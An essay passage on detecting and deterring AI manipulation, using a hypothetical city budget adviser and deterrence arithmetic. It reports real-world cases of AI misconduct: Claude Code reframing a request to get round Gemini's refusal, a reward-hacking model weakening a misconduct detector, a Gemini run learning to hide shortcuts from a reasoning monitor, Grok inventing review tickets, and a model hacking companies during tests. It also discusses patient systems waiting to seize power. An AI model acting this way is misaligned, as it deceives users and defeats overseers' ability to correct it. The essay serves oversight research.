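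This evidence exists only if someone keeps the conversations, and people have good reasons not to want that. About one in 300 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or abuse. In the copyright case, OpenAI compared handing over whole conversations to letting someone listen to an entire private discussion instead of a five-second clip, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*. The judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the reduced sample, removal of identifying details and protective order were enough to protect them.

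Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, because a long conversation about someone's job, illness and marriage may still identify them. Removing more detail makes the record less useful. An auditor checking whether an adviser treats lonely people differently needs to know who is lonely, but a careful editor would remove that information. Records can also help the manipulator, since a system that remembers everything a person has confided has more information to use in manipulating them.

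Some conversations leave no lasting central record. People can delete their chats or use a private mode in which the company keeps them only briefly, and a model that runs on someone's own phone or computer doesn't have to send anything to its developer. People are more likely to delete conversations about embarrassing or painful subjects, and those may be the ones in which they were easiest to manipulate. Their absence could bias a statistical comparison, whereas random deletion would mainly make the sample smaller.

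A model on a personal device is harder to monitor in use but can be easier to test. If its developer publishes the model, anyone can run it repeatedly, change one detail at a time and examine its internal activity, and the developer can't withdraw or alter testers' copies. Such testing works well for steering built into the model, but less well for steering that depends on what the model has learned about the device's owner, because that information stays on the device.

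How much overseers must intrude on users' privacy therefore depends on the kind of manipulation they want to catch. They can find strong, uniform steering with invented users or a few hundred volunteers, without reading anyone else's private messages. Detecting weak steering takes many more conversations, but software can generate most of them. Overseers have a strong reason to look at real people's records only when the steering is targeted. Even then, they could use a random sample and automated summaries, as Anthropic did, and obtain individual transcripts only with consent.

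Volunteers are a poor substitute for that random sample. Residents who offer their transcripts to an auditor probably already doubt the adviser, and an adviser that manipulates only the residents who trust it most would have answered the volunteers honestly.

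## Whether manipulation becomes harder or easier to expose as AI advances

An auditor who finds nothing in this month's transcripts can look again next month, so the city's adviser has to stay hidden for as long as somebody could still punish it. If the chance of exposure is 5% each month, its manipulation stays hidden for a year with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, and for two years with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. A monthly chance of h gives a total chance of exposure over T months of

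q = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

The adviser's deterrence threshold is still 10%. If overseers could catch the adviser only while it was manipulating people, a two-month campaign before the vote would carry a 9.8% risk of being caught, just low enough to be worthwhile. Extending the campaign to three months would raise the risk to 14%, enough to deter the adviser.

A short campaign isn't necessarily safe for the adviser, though, because a resident can discover in June what the adviser did to her in March. The risk depends on how long the adviser can still be punished. Suppose the council can cancel the contract for a year after the vote, but by the end of that year it has let its budget staff go and can't manage without the adviser. If the risk of exposure stays at 5% a month, the total risk over the two-month campaign and the following year is 51%.

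| Months until the adviser is beyond punishment | Chance of exposure by then, at 5% a month | Monthly chance of exposure needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 46% | 0.9% |
| 24 | 71% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.2% |

Overseers can therefore still deter manipulation without getting better at detecting it, by staying able to punish it for longer. If the city keeps enough staff for five years to run its own budget, a monthly risk of exposure of about 0.2% is enough to deter the adviser. This assumes that the backlash would be just as severe after five years, and that the adviser cares as much about a distant loss as an immediate one.

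It also assumes that the risk is the same every month, whatever has happened so far. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nobody can detect the adviser's method, and otherwise a 10% chance of exposure each month. The risk in the first month is still 5%, but the campaign now stays hidden for two years with probability 54% rather than 29%. If it does, there is a 93% chance that nobody can detect the method, so two years without a scandal shouldn't reassure the council much.

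### Systems that wait until they hold power

Keeping the power to punish for longer doesn't help overseers if the system does nothing wrong until that power is gone, as with the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who gives his throne to two daughters who stop flattering him once they have power over him.

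An adviser of this kind could answer every question about schools and permits honestly, win the vote on its merits, and misuse the budget only once nobody could take back control of it. It could not be caught manipulating anyone before the vote, because it would not be doing so, and it would lose nothing if it were exposed afterwards. The optimist's claim that an AI does better to earn trust honestly would be true of this system, but the city would still lose control of its budget.

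Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen because they could test cars on real roads and understand the device that produced the misleading readings. But nobody should give an AI a real opportunity to seize power just to see what it does, and its internal workings may be too hard to understand.

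Waiting is also risky for the AI, since developers often replace their models. If the council has a 5% chance each month of switching to another adviser, a system that needs to wait two years has a 29% chance of still being in use. This gives it a reason to act early, while it can still be punished, unless it expects its replacement to share its aims. The council could also hand over power in stages, starting with the parks budget. That would expose an impatient system, but a patient one would avoid detection by managing the parks well.

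The remaining hope is to find evidence of the system's aims before it acts on them. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous systems may have to be aware of their goals in many different situations, because they couldn't otherwise follow a coherent plan without getting caught. A lie detector would then be able to look for that awareness, but the researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

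### What makes exposure more likely

If a system manipulates people while it can still be punished, its chance of staying hidden depends on how the monthly risk of exposure changes. If that risk starts at 5% and grows by a tenth of its value each month, the manipulation has a 32% chance of staying hidden for a year and less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for two. If the risk instead shrinks by a tenth of its value each month, the chance is 69% for a year and 60% forever.

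Cheaper monitoring raises the adviser's risk of exposure. Suppose the adviser manipulates 100 people a month, and a monitoring model that reads one of these conversations has a 0.5% chance of finding evidence that would convince the council. If the council can afford to check only a tenth of conversations, the monthly risk is about 5%. If the price falls enough for it to check them all, the risk rises to 39%, provided the monitor doesn't miss every case for the same reason. The price may not have to fall much, since a weak warden prevented nearly as much manipulation as a strong one in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations.

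Archives grow, and later models can reread them. A manipulative message from an AI adviser therefore has to escape detection by today's monitors and by every better one that reads it while the record survives. Suppose current monitors have a 2% chance of exposing a manipulation campaign, and each year a new model rereads the archive with a 10% chance of exposing what earlier ones missed. The total chance of exposure is 12% after one rereading and 42% after five. If the developer deletes the records before the first rereading, it stays at 2%.

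Some old conversations become easier to judge over time, even without better models. A council may be unable to check an AI adviser's forecast about a bridge repair when it is made, but engineers can inspect the bridge three years later. One wrong forecast proves little. But if 40 forecasts turn out wrong and 30 of the errors favoured the adviser's own plans, that is unlikely to be chance. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 30 of 40 would favour its plans only about once in 900 times. Checking forecasts against outcomes is one of the few ways to catch a manipulator whose conclusions its overseers can't evaluate, although it works only for claims that later events can confirm or refute.

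Rereading may do less to deter manipulation than to repair the damage it causes. The developer may have retired the adviser by the time a better model finds the manipulation, so the prospect of discovery would deter the adviser only if it cared about what happened after its retirement. Residents could still reconsider what the adviser had told them, and the developer could check whether newer models manipulate people in the same way.

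### What makes exposure less likely

More persuasive AI systems may need fewer obvious tactics to get the same result, which leaves less evidence for a monitor or a later reader to find. They could also rely more on selective truths and deniable lies, which are hard to prove manipulative even if records are kept for a long time.

People may also see less of what AI systems do. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects examples of AI misconduct that users posted on X. In one, the coding assistant Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video. Gemini refused, so Claude Code reframed the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. This became public because a user was watching and posted a screenshot. As people hand whole tasks to AI agents that deal with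 other agents, fewer such exchanges will have a human witness. The logs may survive, but people are unlikely to read them without a reason to.

Another AI will usually read those logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to use one because 183,420 posts were far too many for them to read. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts, including some about Claude. On a test set of 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But any blind spots the models shared could have gone unnoticed, as in Anthropic's search of Claude conversations.

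An AI system could weaken a tool meant to detect its misconduct if it helps to build that tool. Anthropic researchers trained a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks, then asked it to help write code for their safety study. It produced a weaker tool for detecting misconduct, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers caught this because they were studying a model they had reason to distrust. A developer that trusted its model might install the tool and be falsely reassured by its reports.

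These trends could make recent manipulation harder to expose and old manipulation easier. The newest systems might use methods that monitors can't recognise until a year or two later. If the delay is eighteen months, the adviser has reason to worry when the city can cancel the contract for three years, but not when it can cancel for only one. So faster progress in detection may not help if people also hand over power faster.

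### How manipulation adapts to detection

Better detection can also make the remaining deception harder to detect. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes attempts to suppress deception as a selection pressure that favours more covert kinds. This can happen even if the model isn't planning to evade its overseers, because developers can train away only the misconduct they notice.

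A recent accident at Google shows how misleading the results can look. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

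According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

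The rise in the silent share from 11.2% to 36.4% would not be alarming by itself, because the share would also rise if training eliminated most of the openly discussed shortcuts and left the silent ones alone, which would be a large improvement. But if the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

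This was a small run that was not used in any product, and the shortcuts were not attempts to manipulate people. But it suggests that fewer visible signs of misconduct need not mean less misconduct. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors for this reason. He adds that reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable anyway, and that the new model is much more aware of when someone is testing it. It can often get past monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, just as the bookshop chatbots sold less when they hid their intent.

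The Anthropic model that weakened the detector also adapted when researchers tried to correct it with human feedback. It behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved in programming tasks, The Decoder reports. An overseer who checked only the chats would have thought the correction had worked.

Training can also make a model's misbehavior easier to detect, even when it doesn't reduce it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe an experiment at the company Scale in which models were rewarded for following hints such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A", even when the hints were wrong. Ordinary models usually followed the hints without admitting it. Models that had first been trained to acknowledge the influence of such hints still followed them, but almost always admitted it. It is less clear that this training would work on a system with an aim that confessing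 would endanger.

### What a count of incidents can and can't show

Public reports of incidents are another possible source of evidence if nobody can rely on visible signs in a single model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last. Each incident involved either "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour. Many were not manipulation, such as when an agent deleted files it had been told to leave alone. About three quarters received the lowest qualifying score, meaning that the evidence was clear but partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about the report.

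More discussion of AI doesn't fully explain the rise, because posts that passed a first, very lenient screening for scheming increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold. But several new coding models and agent systems came out during those months, so people were probably giving AI more opportunities to misbehave. Users may also have become better at recognising and documenting misconduct. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say their method can't measure how often models misbehave, because it doesn't count interactions in which nothing went wrong.

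It also cannot count the incidents that nobody noticed. The table gives three hypothetical histories that would each produce 65 reports in the first month and 319 in the last.

| What changed | True incidents, first month | Share reported | True incidents, last month | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct became more common | 650 | 10% | 3,190 | 10% |
| People reported more of it | 650 | 10% | 650 | 49% |
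| Misconduct became far more common and harder to catch | 650 | 10% | 31,900 | 1% |

The council can't tell from the count whether the second history or the third happened, though the second should please it and the third should frighten it. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, as the Google run shows.

Caught cases may also be a poor guide to how long manipulation stays hidden. One user spent months submitting edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok, which invented ticket numbers, review queues and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. "I got played", the user wrote on X, as Common Dreams reports. We know how long the deception lasted only because Grok admitted it when the user confronted it. Deceptions that are still going on don't appear in the data, and they may be the longest.

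Companies' decisions about disclosure also affect the count. In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three real companies during security tests, but the public didn't learn of it until September, so a tally of public incidents would have omitted the break-ins for four months. Google had notified the companies but thought public disclosure was unwarranted because the incidents caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

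Standard tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows how many opportunities each model had. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Researchers can compare these rates from one model to the next, but the rates include only the cheating that Gray Swan's checks recognised, and they don't measure how much misconduct overseers miss in ordinary use.

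### Planting manipulation to see who finds it

Overseers could estimate how much manipulation they miss by planting some and counting how much of it they find. The council's auditor could have a model write 100 manipulative conversations with invented residents, mix them into the archive, and let the reviewers work as usual. If the reviewers find 20, they catch about 20% of this kind of manipulation, though the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. If they also found 30 real cases that year, the archive probably held about 150 real cases. Without the planted conversations, the council couldn't tell whether those 30 were nearly all the cases or a small fraction.

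The same test could measure how well reviewers can expose manipulation. Reviewers would present their evidence to council members who didn't know which conversations were real. The auditor would record how often the evidence convinced them, then reveal the planted cases before anyone acted. Including honest conversations that looked suspicious would show how often the process produced false alarms. The test would use invented residents because planting manipulation in real people's conversations would repeat what made the Zurich experiment so unpopular.

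Overseers can also estimate how many cases they miss by comparing two separate searches, without planting anything. Suppose a monitoring model finds 60 cases and residents' complaints reveal 40, with 12 cases on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the residents' 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the other cases, its 60 cases imply a total of about 200, of which both searches missed 112. The estimate will be too low if the monitor and the residents tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when the manipulation is subtle.

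Planted tests have a similar weakness, because the tester has to think of the manipulation first. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers can't prove a test model is lying unless they can detect its real belief in some setting. The test lies are therefore all detectable in at least one setting, but real lies may not be. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained for such tests, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a detector fails on one of these models, the model may not have been lying.

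Even an imperfect test becomes more informative if overseers repeat it. They could keep one set of planted conversations unchanged and have the newest available model write a fresh set each year. If the monitors found more of the old set every year but a smaller share of each new one, detection would be improving, but more slowly than manipulation. The old set would have to stay secret, because a monitor trained on it would score well without having improved.

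The overseers would then have to decide whether to publish the results. An adviser with a threshold of 10% has a good reason to be honest if it learns that its overseers expose 20% of manipulation, but if it learns that they expose only 3%, it can infer that its manipulation would probably go unexposed. Keeping a low rate secret might preserve some deterrence, but residents wouldn't know how little protection they have.
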